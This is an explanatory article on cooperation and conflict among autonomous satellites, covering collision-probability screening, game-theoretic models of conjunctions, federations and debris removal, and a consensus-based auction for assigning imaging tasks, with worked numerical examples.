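# Cooperation and conflict among autonomous satellites with partly separate goals

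## Satellites that make their own decisions, and where their goals differ

An autonomous satellite is one whose software chooses maneuvers or tasks without a person approving each choice. The software may run on board or in a ground control center. A satellite's operator is the company, agency or state body that owns or runs it and sets its goals. Many autonomous satellites belong to constellations, groups that one operator runs to provide one service, such as internet access. Constellations of different operators share low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 kilometers, with debris and with satellites that people still direct maneuver by maneuver.

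Operators have good reason to cooperate there, since the fragments of one collision endanger every satellite that crosses the same altitude. But getting out of the way uses fuel and interrupts a satellite's work, so each operator would rather the other did it. Their goals are partly separate, in that both benefit from cooperating but each prefers a different outcome. Researchers who study autonomous satellites want to know how software behaves in such situations, and how far people can predict and control the result.

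### One conjunction, from prediction to maneuver

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. In late August 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) found one between its Earth observation satellite Aeolus and Starlink 44, a satellite in SpaceX's internet constellation. Holger Krag, director of ESA's space safety office, said in an email quoted by Gizmodo that his team had noticed the approach about five days ahead. At ESA, people then made the decisions that software would make on an autonomous satellite.

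Any such prediction rests on an ephemeris, a table of a satellite's expected positions over the coming days. The operator can include planned maneuvers, but outsiders who track the satellite by radar don't know about these and can only project its current orbit forward. In the latest revision of its handbook on collision avoidance, NASA (2026) asks operators of satellites in low Earth orbit for seven days of predicted positions, updated at least daily (three times a day for satellites that dip below 500 kilometers). Each position should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, which grows with time.

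Screening means checking a predicted path against those of other objects to find conjunctions. The US Space Force does this for much of the world. Its software moves an imaginary volume along the protected satellite's path and flags any object that enters it. Each entry produces a standard warning message, according to NASA's introduction to the procedure. The volume is far larger than the satellites, so most warnings don't require a maneuver. ESA's *Anatomy of a debris incident*, written before the large constellations arrived, reports several hundred potential conjunctions a year for a mission like Swarm, three satellites that map Earth's magnetic field. About ten of these needed particular attention, and a typical Earth observation mission maneuvered once or twice a year.

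To pick out the dangerous few, operators compute the probability of collision, the estimated chance that the conjunction ends in impact. The traditional calculation works in the plane perpendicular to the two objects' relative motion. If the objects are small compared with the uncertainty, and the uncertainty is equal in both directions of that plane, it reduces to

P ≈ (R² / 2s²) × exp(−d² / 2s²)

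where R is the combined radius of the two objects, d the predicted miss distance and s the standard deviation of their relative position. Suppose, purely for illustration, that R is 5 meters, d is 200 meters and s is 100 meters. The probability is then about 1.7 in 10,000. If better tracking halves s and the predicted miss distance stays put, the probability drops a hundredfold, to about 1.7 in a million. But if s is a full kilometer the probability is also low, about 1.2 in 100,000, and here the low figure reflects ignorance more than safety. This is why NASA tells operators to check the quality of the tracking data before they act on the number.

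ESA moves a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. NASA recommends the same threshold, and so does *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, 2026), which Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX signed. The collision probability for ESA's Aeolus satellite passed that threshold on a Thursday evening, according to SpaceWar's *ESA spacecraft dodges large constellation*, a reprint of ESA's account. SpaceX had told ESA that it did not plan to act at that point. ESA's engineers prepared a maneuver that would raise Aeolus by 350 meters and kept monitoring the risk. By Sunday the probability was near 1 in 1,000, and they sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter. ESA (2019) wrote that this was the first time it had moved a spacecraft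 to avoid a satellite in a large constellation.

The wait from Thursday to Sunday was ordinary practice. A late maneuver has to be larger than an early one to achieve the same separation, but the estimated risk of most conjunctions falls as new tracking data come in, so an operator who waits often doesn't need to maneuver at all. The operator can wait until the commitment point, the last moment before a conjunction when a satellite can still plan and carry out a maneuver safely. Sometimes there is little time to wait. ESA's *Swarm dodges collision during climb to escape Sun's wrath* describes a case in which the team had eight hours' notice of approaching debris instead of the usual day or more, with another maneuver already scheduled.

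NASA recommends that an avoidance maneuver reduce the collision probability by a factor of about 30, to roughly 3 in a million, and that the operator screen the new path for other possible collisions before flying it. This is enough when the other object is debris, which cannot maneuver. If it is a working satellite with thrusters, its operator has probably seen the same warning and may also be preparing a maneuver, and the two maneuvers together can be worse than none. The operators therefore have to settle which of them has maneuver responsibility, meaning the duty to move, while the other keeps to its announced path until the encounter is over.

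### What "autonomous" means in flight

Engineers have generally used "autonomous" for satellites that compute, decide and execute their maneuvers on board. In *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (2023), Hejduk, Miller and colleagues argue that the distinction should instead depend on whether a satellite's plans reach other operators, and the organizations that screen for collisions on their behalf, before the satellite carries them out. If a satellite has a near-continuous link to its control center, it makes no difference to anyone else which of the two computes the maneuvers, since information passes between them within moments. A satellite steered from the ground without notice to others is therefore harder to operate near than one that plans on board and publishes its plans early.

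Starlink shows why timing is the difficulty. Four of the paper's nine authors worked at SpaceX, so its description of the software is first-hand, though it dates from 2023. About every ten minutes, each satellite recomputes its position and checks whether it will stay within its assigned slot for the next 48 hours. If not, the software plans a burn. It can make routine changes only to the part of the plan more than 12 hours ahead (3 hours for satellites climbing to or descending from their working orbit). Only the collision-avoidance part of the software can change anything sooner. A satellite at its working altitude typically burns within about five hours of the plan becoming final.

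The Space Force screens every eight hours. A file that just misses one round has to wait for the next, so NASA tells operators to allow up to 16 hours for a planned maneuver to pass through the system. Starlink's engineers partly avoid this delay by requesting an unusually large screening volume. The many messages that result give each satellite data on the objects around its path, which it can use to test new maneuvers by itself.

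The map works well for debris. For conventional satellites it works only with a prior agreement, such as the one between SpaceX and NASA. SpaceX does all the avoiding, and NASA publishes its maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then sticks to them. Hejduk and colleagues, who are hardly neutral, judge the arrangement effective but note its drawbacks. SpaceX has to make every avoidance maneuver, and NASA gives up the freedom to change its plans. For two constellations that both replan at short notice, they found no safe solution under the procedures of the time, because neither operator can learn the other's near-term plans soon enough. Even an agreement about who dodges would not be enough, because the satellite that is supposed to stay on course may be making a routine adjustment at that moment.

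Faster screening would ease this. The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian service to take over conjunction warnings from the Space Force. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) sets out the plan. According to the office, the service is meant to offer continuous and on-demand screening, including of trial paths an operator has not yet adopted. NASA's four-satellite Starling mission prompted a more specialized remedy, a ground hub through which two constellations that replan quickly could exchange plans.

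Autonomous satellites also differ in how their software makes decisions, though people often call all of the methods "AI". The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as "maneuver if the probability of collision still exceeds 1 in 10,000 at the commitment point". An automated planner uses a model of the spacecraft written by engineers to search for a sequence of actions that meets the goals within limits on fuel, power and time. A learned policy maps observations to actions using parameters set by training, often through trial and error in simulation. In a language-model agent, a large language model trained mainly on text chooses the next step and issues commands through other software.

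Most satellites now flying autonomously run on rules and planners. Starlink's maneuver software combines the two, according to Hejduk and colleagues. Such automation is older than the present interest in AI. When Clement and Barrett surveyed the field for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Coordination Challenges for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2002), the company ORBCOMM had already automated almost all the work of running its communications satellites, except investigating faults and devising ways around them. It did so by treating each satellite as if it were the only one.

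Learned models have also flown, mostly for tasks other than steering. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) cites flight demonstrations on single spacecraft in which the model sorts images, either to screen out clouds or to choose which data to send down first. It rates AI on a single satellite as highly mature and constellations whose members decide together as moderately mature, with "very high" difficulty of deployment and verification. These are one author's qualitative grades, but they fit the rest of the record. The evidence of use in current operations is weakest for language-model agents. In the opinion piece *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Halliwell (2026) is optimistic about AI in general but still puts its help with running large constellations in the near future. The evidence on learned policies and language-model agents that coordinate several satellites is therefore mostly experimental,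 and it should not be taken to describe Starlink.

### Where separate goals come from

Satellites' goals can differ because they have different owners. Two operators both want to avoid a collision, but each has its own customers, fuel budget and tolerance for risk. An operator that acts when the collision probability reaches 1 in 100,000 will respond to conjunctions that another operator, using the usual threshold, ignores. Operators may also differ over what data to share. NASA regards the claim that ephemerides contain important trade secrets as "simply not compelling", and the signatories of the AIAA document agree to share them without restriction, but treat the state of a satellite's mission equipment as proprietary. When one satellite is passing through another operator's orbit, the same document gives the operator already there more say in who moves. It doesn't always require the newcomer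 to move, because the operator of a heavily automated constellation may prefer to move its own satellite.

Goals can also diverge inside a single organization. Clement and Barrett describe a line of NASA-led Earth observation missions with separate science objectives, among them CloudSat, which carries a radar for clouds and precipitation, and Calipso, which measures aerosols and clouds with a laser. Scientists can combine the measurements to study how aerosols affect rain, but this may require one team to point its instrument where another team needs it. An earlier pair of satellites, EO-1 and Landsat-7, avoided this problem. EO-1 flew less than a minute behind Landsat-7, whose staff chose their targets without regard to EO-1 and passed on the list. Because EO-1 existed to test instruments, its team had little reason to want different targets. Clement and Barrett expected most later pairs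 to need negotiation. They add that even aboard one spacecraft, the teams behind different instruments compete for its resources.

The third source of differing goals is the way satellites are rewarded, which can matter even when they share an owner and a mission. For example, two satellites might each be able to photograph either a fire, worth 10 points to the mission, or a flood, worth 6. If they split up, the mission gains 16 points. But if each satellite is rewarded with the full value of its own pictures, even when the other has taken the same one, both will photograph the fire. Each will earn 10 points and be working as designed, but the mission will have two pictures of one event. Clement and Barrett assume the safer design, in which planners maximize the total value of all the data that reach the ground, but that total is harder to optimize when satellites cannot communicate continuously.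 Individual rewards are tempting because each satellite can compute its own.

Whatever the source, separate goals matter only where one satellite's choice affects what another can do. That happens through a fairly short list of things:

- Orbital space. Constellations at nearly the same altitude meet again and again, so the AIAA document advises neighbors to keep at least a few kilometers of altitude between them.
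- Radio spectrum. Two satellites transmitting on the same frequency toward the same region can drown out each other's signals without ever coming close.
- Downlink time, the minutes during which a satellite can send data to a ground antenna. Clement and Barrett report that teams flying deep-space missions booked antennas weeks to months ahead.
- Observation targets. Duplication is often a waste, though for CloudSat and Calipso looking at the same place was the whole point.
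- Fuel. Satellites do not normally pool it. What operators divide is the burden of spending it.
- Computing. Processors in a group may be very unequal, in which case it can be better to let the strongest one plan for all, at a cost in its own power and time.

Satellites of different operators can also share on purpose. In a federation they voluntarily provide one another with services such as data relay, and the Mars orbiters that Clement and Barrett expected to relay signals for other missions' landers come close to that idea. A swarm is a group whose members exchange information and divide decisions among themselves, usually under one operator and by means of a task-sharing protocol. (ESA's Swarm satellites, despite the name, take their orders from the ground.)

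### Common, mixed and opposed interests

Game theorists sort situations by how the parties rank the possible outcomes. In a common-interest situation, all the parties rank them the same way. StarLight, a mission NASA had proposed when Clement and Barrett wrote, was to use two spacecraft as one telescope, with the first reflecting starlight to the second. If they drifted apart, both would lose the observation. Neither could gain at the other's expense, so they would have nothing to bargain over. Coordination would still be hard, because the design called for positioning to within centimeters.

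In a fully opposed situation, whatever is better for one party is worse for the other. About the closest example in orbit is an inspection satellite trying to approach a military satellite whose operator tries to keep it at a distance. Even these two operators presumably want to avoid a collision, so the pure case is an idealization. Most encounters between operators fall between full agreement and full opposition, and game theorists call them mixed-motive. The standard example is a conjunction between two maneuverable satellites, where both operators want one of the satellites to move but each would prefer that the other do it.

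When such an encounter goes badly, the cause may be miscoordination, a conflict of interest or a technical failure. In miscoordination, incompatible choices lead to a bad outcome when all the parties would have preferred another. For example, two satellites may both maneuver to avoid a collision and steer into each other. Each maneuver is sensible on its own, and exchanging plans a few hours earlier would have prevented the collision.

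Operators' interests can conflict even when they know each other's plans and deadlines perfectly. Hejduk and colleagues give an example in which one operator has to commit to a maneuver 24 hours before the encounter and the other only 12 hours before. The second operator can wait until the first one's deadline, when the first must either move or trust the second to do so. If the first always moves, the second never has to make an avoidance maneuver. They see no technical scheme that removes this advantage, and leave it to licensing authorities to issue guidance on sharing maneuvers fairly and check the records afterward.

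A technical failure can happen without incompatible or selfish choices, for example when a thruster breaks or a ground station goes down and the command to move never arrives. To an observer, it can look the same as a failure caused by those choices. A satellite may hold its course because its thrusters don't work, or because its operator received the warning after the commitment point, considers the risk acceptable, or is waiting for the other side to give in. The other operator often has to decide whether to move before it knows the reason.

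## What game theory predicts when satellites share an orbit or a network

An operator that must decide before it knows what the other side will do faces a problem that game theory can analyze. A game has players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It is useful for prediction because players who reach it have no reason to leave it on their own, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

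A player can be an engineer at a console, a fixed rule or an automated planner. The calculations are the same as long as each player's choices serve its own payoffs. The results below come from such calculations, from simulations of invented missions and from people playing a board game, and none come from software in flight.

### Two satellites and one maneuver

Two operators, A and B, have satellites that will certainly collide unless at least one of them moves. In this example, with illustrative numbers, an operator that moves its satellite loses 1, for fuel and missed work, and each operator loses 100 if the satellites collide. If only one satellite moves, they pass safely. If both move, neither operator knowing the other's plan, they still collide with probability 0.1, so each operator expects to lose 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.

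| Cost to A, cost to B | B moves | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves** | 11, 11 | 1, 0 |
| **A holds course** | 0, 1 | 100, 100 |

The game has two equilibria with assigned roles. In one, A moves and B holds course. A's loss is 1 and would rise to 100 if A also held course, while B's loss is 0 and would rise to 11 if B also moved, so neither has reason to change. In the other equilibrium, they swap roles. Both equilibria avoid a collision, but the operator that holds course loses nothing, so each operator prefers the equilibrium in which the other moves.

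If the operators can't communicate, and nothing about the encounter marks one of them as the one to move, each has to guess. Say that B moves with probability q. A's expected costs are then

moving: 11q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 10q

holding course: 0 × q + 100 × (1 − q) = 100 − 100q

These are equal when q = 0.9. If B moves more often than that, A does better to hold course, and if B moves less often, A does better to move. The same holds with the names reversed. This gives a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each satellite moves with probability 0.9. Both hold course and collide in 1% of encounters. Both move in 81% and collide in a tenth of those, so the total collision risk is 9.1%.

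Each operator's expected loss is 10 in the mixed equilibrium, but only 1 if it agrees to make every maneuver itself. Even the operator that always moves is therefore much better off with the agreement.

Making a collision worse for the operators does not always make it less likely. In the conjunction example, making a collision ten times as bad leaves the risk at 9.1%. A harsher penalty does help in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Game-Theoretic System Design in the Development of Space Power* (Hayhurst and Colombi, 2021) gives the game payoffs under which the drivers crash in 4% of cases when each is guessing what the other will do. Doubling the penalty for a crash reduces this to 1%. The results differ because two drivers who both swerve are safe, whereas two satellites that both move may still collide. Most of the danger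 in the conjunction example already comes from simultaneous maneuvers, and operators who fear a collision more make slightly more of them.

A closer match is a game that Hayhurst and Colombi call Stoplight. Two drivers reach an intersection at the same moment. Each driver would most like to go while the other stops, then to stop while the other goes, then for both to stop, and would least like to crash. The operators rank the outcomes of a conjunction in the same order. Hayhurst and Colombi recommend a correlated equilibrium, in which the players base their choices on a signal that both can see, such as a traffic light. A and B could toss a coin. The operator that loses the toss moves, since it expects the other to hold course and would face a loss of 100 if it also held course. The winner holds course, since it would face a loss of 11 if it also moved. Nobody has to enforce the result, and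 each operator's expected loss falls from 10 to 0.5. The give-way rules that researchers have proposed for satellites would work as signals of the same kind.

Unlike the players in this game, real neighboring constellations meet repeatedly, so they can take turns, or one can refuse to move today because the other refused last month. They also don't choose at the same time, which gives the operator with the later commitment point the advantage that Hejduk and colleagues described.

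If a maneuver costs A 10 instead of 1, perhaps because its satellite is short of fuel, the mixed equilibrium does not have A move less often, as one would expect. A's probability of moving stays at 0.9 and B's drops to about 0.82, because each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent between moving and staying. No operator would adopt that policy on purpose. The mixed equilibrium makes more sense as a picture of two parties guessing about each other than as a forecast of how often each one moves. That forecast has to come from operators' maneuver records.

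Operators also do not know each other's payoffs. An operator that maneuvers at the usual collision probability of 1 in 10,000 acts as if a collision were about as bad as 10,000 maneuvers, and one that maneuvers at 1 in 100,000 acts as if it were about as bad as 100,000. If only the stricter operator wants to move, and both know this, there is no dilemma.

The assumption that operators optimize is weakest for satellites that run on fixed rules, which don't randomize their choices. If two of them follow the rule "move when the risk passes the threshold", both move every time, and in the example they collide in 10% of cases, slightly worse than if they had randomized. The rule works well against debris but fails when both satellites use it. A satellite that never moves does well as long as everyone knows it won't move and it never meets another of the same kind.

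### Joining a federation

Most Earth observation satellites pass over their own ground stations rarely and briefly, which limits how much data they can send down. Grogan's *Orbital Federates* presents federation, in which operators lease spare capacity to one another, as a way around this limit. But each operator has to pay for compatible equipment before it can be sure that the others will cooperate.

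Grogan and his co-authors model the choice between joining a federation and staying independent as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint federation is worth 5 to each operator and independence 3, and that an operator gets 0 if it prepares for a federation that its partner never joins. If the partner joins with probability p, joining is worth 5p on average, which is more than 3 only when p is above 0.6. Joining together and staying independent together are both equilibria.

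An operator in this game has no incentive to exploit a cooperative partner, because it gets 5 by joining too and only 3 by staying out. Valencia-Romero and Grogan, in *The Strategy Dynamics of Collective Systems*, distinguish two motives for not cooperating. Fear is what a player gains by holding back when the other also holds back, and greed is what it gains by holding back when the other cooperates. The stag hunt involves only fear. In the conjunction game, where cooperating means moving, the only motive is greed, since an operator gains by holding course if the other moves but is better off moving if it expects the other to hold course.

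A pair of operators in a stag hunt would both prefer the federation, yet that alone doesn't make it the likelier result. Game theorists call the equilibrium with the higher payoffs payoff-dominant. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that looks better to players who have no idea what the others will do and give each possibility even odds. At even odds joining is worth 2.5 and independence 3, so independence is risk-dominant here. Grogan and Valencia-Romero (2019), in *Strategic risk dominance in collective systems design*, turn the comparison into a number. For each operator they compute the threshold

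u = (independence − failed federation) / (successful federation − failed federation)

which is 3/5 in the example. They then combine the operators' thresholds in the weighted average log measure of the economist Reinhard Selten:

R = w₁ ln(u₁ / (1 − u₁)) + w₂ ln(u₂ / (1 − u₂)) + …

The weights w sum to 1. With two operators, each weight is one half. With more, the weights depend on how strongly each operator's participation affects the others' payoffs. A positive R means independence is risk-dominant, and a negative R favors federation. In the example, R is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Grogan and Valencia-Romero trust comparisons of R between designs more than its absolute value.

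Theory gives some reason to expect risk dominance to predict behavior. In *Federated Space Systems Tradespace Exploration for Strategic Robustness*, Stern and Grogan cite decades of work on players who meet repeatedly and keep adjusting their choices toward higher payoffs, where more starting points lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium than to the other. They also cite a result that supports the same prediction for single encounters when players aren't quite certain of the payoffs. Simulations by Stern, Valencia-Romero and Grogan support it too, according to Arizona State University's *Published in Design Science* (2022). But the simulated agents were deciding about a new mobile computing technology, so the study is only indirect evidence about satellites.

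Designers can lower R by raising the value of a successful federation or by reducing the loss from a failed one. Grogan (2018), in *Game-theoretic Risk Assessment for Distributed Systems (GRADS)*, warns that the first approach tends to produce designs that work very well when operators cooperate and badly when they don't. Suppose the operators in the example choose equipment that is still of some use alone, so that an operator gets 2 if the federation fails and 4.5 if it succeeds. The threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and R from 0.41 to −0.41, so federation becomes risk-dominant, though the operators give up a tenth of the best outcome. Grogan, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Actor Value Modeling for Federated Systems*, found a similar trade-off in a simplified model of two satellite operators, where more conservative designs reduced the risk with only a minor loss of value.

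Stern and Grogan work through a fuller case with two invented companies. One takes pictures of Earth, and the other sells internet access through a constellation of 3,280 satellites. In a federation, the imaging company would pay the internet company $10 million a month to relay its pictures. The imaging company's best independent design has nine satellites and three ground stations and is worth $347 million over its life. Its best federated design has twelve satellites and no ground stations, and is worth $704 million. If the internet company then refuses to cooperate, the imaging company has to rent ground stations and loses $689 million. The internet company, already worth about $9 billion, stands to gain $297 million and risks only $11 million.

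So the imaging company needs to be more than 74% sure that its partner will cooperate, and the communications company only about 4% sure. R is −1.11, and Stern and Grogan conclude from this that both should join. But R is an average, and the two companies' risks are very different. If its partner were as likely to cooperate as not, the imaging company would expect about $8 million from joining and $347 million from staying out. It has good reason to join only if it realizes that its partner has almost nothing to lose and will therefore probably cooperate.

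People may not reason this way, and researchers have used games with human players to find out. Grogan, Golkar and colleagues argue in *Multi-stakeholder Interactive Simulation for Federated Satellite Systems* that economic models can omit technical feasibility and technical models can misrepresent what the parties value. Grogan and de Weck (2015), in *Interactive simulation games to assess federated satellite system concepts*, therefore built a tabletop game around a technical model of a federation. In play-testing sessions, players joined or stayed out to minimize opportunity cost, meaning what they would have to give up elsewhere. Hardware they already had was a barrier to joining. Because the first operator to equip itself has nobody to exchange data with, players formed partnerships. They often underestimated the network's complexity and robustness. These impressions from testing a prototype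 don't measure the rate of cooperation, but they suggest that earlier purchases and misjudgments of the network matter, though the two-by-two game leaves both out.

Orbital Federates, a game from the same line of work, has a computer version that needs no human players. Grogan and Valencia-Romero used it to estimate payoffs, in the game's own currency, for three operators, averaging 1,000 runs for each combination of choices. In an ambitious design, operator 1 provides a relay satellite and a ground station, and all three operators' satellites can communicate with one another. In a cautious design, the satellites have no links to one another, and operator 1 flies its own radar satellite, which gives it some income whatever the others do.

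| Operator | Ambitious: value if all join | Ambitious: threshold | Cautious: value if all join | Cautious: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, relay and ground services | 100 | 0.917 | 271 | 0.277 |
| 2, radar images | 536 | 0.378 | 150 | 0.568 |
| 3, visible-light images | 639 | 0.365 | 378 | 0.418 |

If everyone joins, the ambitious design is worth 1,275 in total and the cautious one 799. But operator 1 loses 1,100 if it joins the ambitious design alone, and the other two depend on it. R is 0.805 for the ambitious design, so independence is risk-dominant, and −0.466 for the cautious one. The drawback of the cautious design is that operator 2's threshold rises above one half. But operator 2's withdrawal would do less damage, because operators 1 and 3 could carry on without it and still earn 33 and 391.

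Something like this has happened to government agencies. The US Department of Defense and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration planned to save money by merging their weather satellites into one program, NPOESS, but ended up with separate successors. Grogan attributes the split to a coordination failure. He also notes that the program's costs grew substantially, and cost growth can end a joint project even when the partners trust each other completely.

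In the agencies' case, as in the models, people choose years before launch whether to cooperate, even if software later runs the data exchange. The stag hunt reduces this to a single choice between joining and staying out. Real operators can begin with a small trial to learn how reliable a partner is. They can also sign contracts, which Grogan and Valencia-Romero leave out. If an operator that backed out had to pay its partner 3, the threshold in the 5-3-0 example would fall to zero. The measure allows for unequal operators, but it requires each operator's payoffs, and competitors have little reason to reveal theirs. The number of combinations to evaluate also doubles with each additional operator, from 8 for three operators to 1,024 for ten.

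### Paying to remove debris

Debris removal involves both fear and greed. A dead satellite endangers every operator with satellites nearby, but whoever removes it pays the full cost. *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management* (2022) therefore treats removal as a public good, meaning that operators benefit whether or not they pay for it.

Suppose, again for illustration, that two operators can each remove one dead object at a cost of 6, and that every object left in orbit costs each operator 4 in added risk and avoidance maneuvers. If both remove their objects, each pays 6. If neither does, each bears 8, so both prefer the first outcome. But whatever the other does, an operator that removes its object spends 6 to save itself 4, so neither removes its object. This is free-riding, and the game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the coin toss in a conjunction,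 an agreement to remove both objects would not enforce itself, because each operator would gain 2 by breaking it.

The price of anarchy measures how much such a group loses when everyone acts separately. In the example, the two operators' total cost is 16 in equilibrium but could have been 12, a ratio of 1.33. If each operator has an object that endangers all of them, the ratio rises to 2 with three operators and 6.7 with ten.

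The loss from self-interested choices is less worrying in some other games. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) concerns agents that each pick one target, much like satellites dividing up observations. The group earns the value of every target covered. Many ways of setting the agents' rewards guarantee at least half of the best possible total. The paper also proves that the very bad cases are close to cases with an optimal equilibrium, so a small change in the problem can remove most of the loss. The operators in the debris example have no comparable protection, and every newcomer adds to the damage that the others ignore.

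The prediction changes if there is a tipping point. At some density of debris, collisions could produce fragments that cause further collisions, in a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management* models nations that must together remove a certain amount of debris to avoid such a catastrophe. It finds two symmetric equilibria, one in which no nation removes anything and one in which all remove equal amounts. Suppose ten nations must together remove 100 objects. A nation that expects each of the others to remove ten can avert the catastrophe by removing ten itself. If it expects the others to remove none, it would have to remove all 100, and may well decide to do nothing. The tipping point makes the game less like a prisoner's dilemma and closer to a stag hunt, in which each nation's best choice depends on what it expects the others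 to do.

A treaty could help steer those expectations. According to *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, a treaty could avert the catastrophe even if a nation defects, by prescribing how much debris the remaining members must then remove. This assumes that every nation signs at the start, though the paper cites an earlier finding by Singer and Musacchio that a debris treaty would probably attract fewer signatories. Cheaper removal technology would make averting the catastrophe more attractive with or without a treaty.

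Sometimes one volunteer is enough, for example when a large derelict threatens a crowded altitude. Valencia-Romero and Grogan analyze this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. In one of their examples, the volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but all get −2 if nobody volunteers. If the players can only guess what the others will do, the chance that nobody volunteers is 11% with two players, 19% with three and about 30% with ten. They compare this to bystanders who each leave an emergency to the others. They find that cutting some of the connections between players helps, because a player has more reason to act when there are fewer others whose volunteering would benefit it.

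The usual remedy for free-riding is to make those who benefit pay. *Space Logistics Analysis and Incentive Design for Commercialization of Orbital Debris Remediation* (2025) models a bargain in which satellite operators pay a fee and the debris-removal company receives an incentive, with government space agencies as possible mediators. In the two-operator example, a fee of 3 from each operator would cover the removal of one object and leave both better off by 1. Each operator might still hope the other would pay for everything, so the fee has to be compulsory or conditional on both paying.

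Ventura, Barillà and colleagues (2025), in *Equity, Responsibility, and Strategy in Planetary Defense*, apply cost-sharing to whole constellations. They divide the total cost using the Shapley value, which charges each operator the average amount it adds to the cost when it joins, taken over every order in which the operators could join. In their three-operator case, cooperation saves up to 27%, but free riders can leave the contributors worse off. These figures depend on the model's assumed costs, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for forecasting savings.

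Operators might cooperate more if the basic debris game were repeated. Hayhurst and Colombi point out that cooperation becomes easier in a prisoner's dilemma when the players meet an unknown or unlimited number of times, because each can respond in kind to the other's last move. But debris removal may offer few rounds, with long gaps between them. Unequal fleets change the prediction more directly. An operator with three times as many satellites at risk would lose 12 from each debris object instead of 4. It would then be in that operator's own interest to pay 6 to remove each object, including the small operator's, and the small operator would benefit without paying.

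The models with a tipping point also assume that everyone knows where it lies. If nations disagree about that, they will disagree about what an equal share is, and a nation that thinks the tipping point is far off has no reason to contribute yet. Some of those who might pay are also not trying to minimize costs. A space agency may remove an object to test a new technology, or because it launched the object and feels responsible for it.

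## Algorithms for dividing work among satellites, tested in simulation

Operators that agree to cooperate still have to decide which satellite does which task. A single operator with many satellites has the same problem but doesn't have to bargain. An Earth observation satellite may be in view of a ground station only about a tenth of the time, which makes it hard for one computer on the ground to plan for all the satellites. Researchers have therefore designed methods for satellites to divide the work themselves by exchanging messages.

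The methods in this section assign work using rules and planners written by engineers, not learned policies, and all the results come from simulations. In most of the simulations, the satellites share one objective and the algorithm only divides the calculation among them. The results are therefore good evidence about how well one operator's satellites can coordinate, but much weaker evidence about satellites whose operators have different goals.

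### Early designs

How closely satellites have to coordinate depends on the task. Clement and Barrett give the example of TechSat-21, a US Air Force concept for clusters of radar satellites. Satellites within a cluster have to coordinate closely because they act together as one large radar, while separate clusters only need to agree on which of them observes what. A joint observation is a shared activity, which means it appears in the plan of every satellite taking part and must have the same time and target in each. If one satellite's planner moves it, the other planners have to make the same change or reject it. Clement and Barrett later made shared activities the basis of a coordination method.

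Missions with separate goals can use a simpler arrangement called a string of pearls. Each satellite in a line adjusts to the one ahead, as EO-1 did to Landsat-7, and ignores those behind. CloudSat followed Calipso, which followed the larger satellite Aqua. The satellites don't need to negotiate over which one adjusts, but the arrangement always favors the one in front.

Bonnet and Tessier (2007), in *Collaboration Among a Satellite Swarm*, thought that the multi-satellite planners of the time assumed too much communication and computing power. They designed a method for 3 to 20 satellites whose orbits come close together near the poles, where pairs can exchange messages as they pass. Each request for a picture has a location, a preferred time and a priority from 1 to 5. When two satellites meet, each sends the other any information it lacks, including new requests, completed requests and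 which satellite intends to do what. Newer entries replace older ones. Information therefore reaches satellites that the original sender never meets.

Bonnet and Tessier propose rules for when two satellites plan to take the same picture. If the picture has a high enough priority, both keep the task in case clouds spoil one of the pictures. Otherwise the task goes to the satellite that can observe closest to the preferred time, unless the other can deliver the picture sooner and observe at nearly as good a time. Because orbits are predictable, a satellite can also calculate whether its messages will reach the other one before either takes the picture. If they won't, the satellite that noticed the overlap usually drops the task, since the other will go ahead regardless. Bonnet and Tessier call one of their rules "altruist", but no satellite sacrifices anything of its own, because all of them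 serve the same mission.

### A consensus-based auction

A more general method is the consensus-based auction, in which satellites bid for tasks without an auctioneer. Zilberstein, Picard and Chien (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Multi-Agent Systems in Space*, include a paper by Guillet and colleagues that builds on a well-known version, the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm. It runs as follows:

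1. Each satellite works out how much every open task would add to its current plan. That amount is its bid. It takes the task with its highest bid, provided no higher bid from another satellite is on record, then recalculates and looks for the next one. It stops when its plan is full or nothing more is worth adding.
2. Satellites within range exchange lists that show the highest known bid for each task, who made it, and how recent the information is.
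3. A satellite that finds a higher bid than its own drops the task. It also drops every task it added afterward, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would be doing the lost task as well.
4. The satellites bid again, and repeat the process until an exchange changes nothing.

Suppose three satellites can photograph four targets, and each satellite can take at most two pictures. The table shows each picture's value to the mission, which depends on the satellite's camera and viewing angle. A satellite's second picture is worth 2 less because turning the camera takes time and power.

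| | Fire | Flood | Volcano | Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Satellite 2 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Satellite 3 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

Satellite 1 starts with the fire at 10 and adds the flood at 8 − 2 = 6. The others choose in the same way, and the bids develop like this:

| | First round | Second round | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite 1 | fire 10, flood 6 | fire 10, harbor 3 | fire 10 |
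| Satellite 2 | fire 9, volcano 5 | volcano 7 | volcano 7 |
| Satellite 3 | flood 9, fire 5 | flood 9, harbor 4 | flood 9, harbor 4 |

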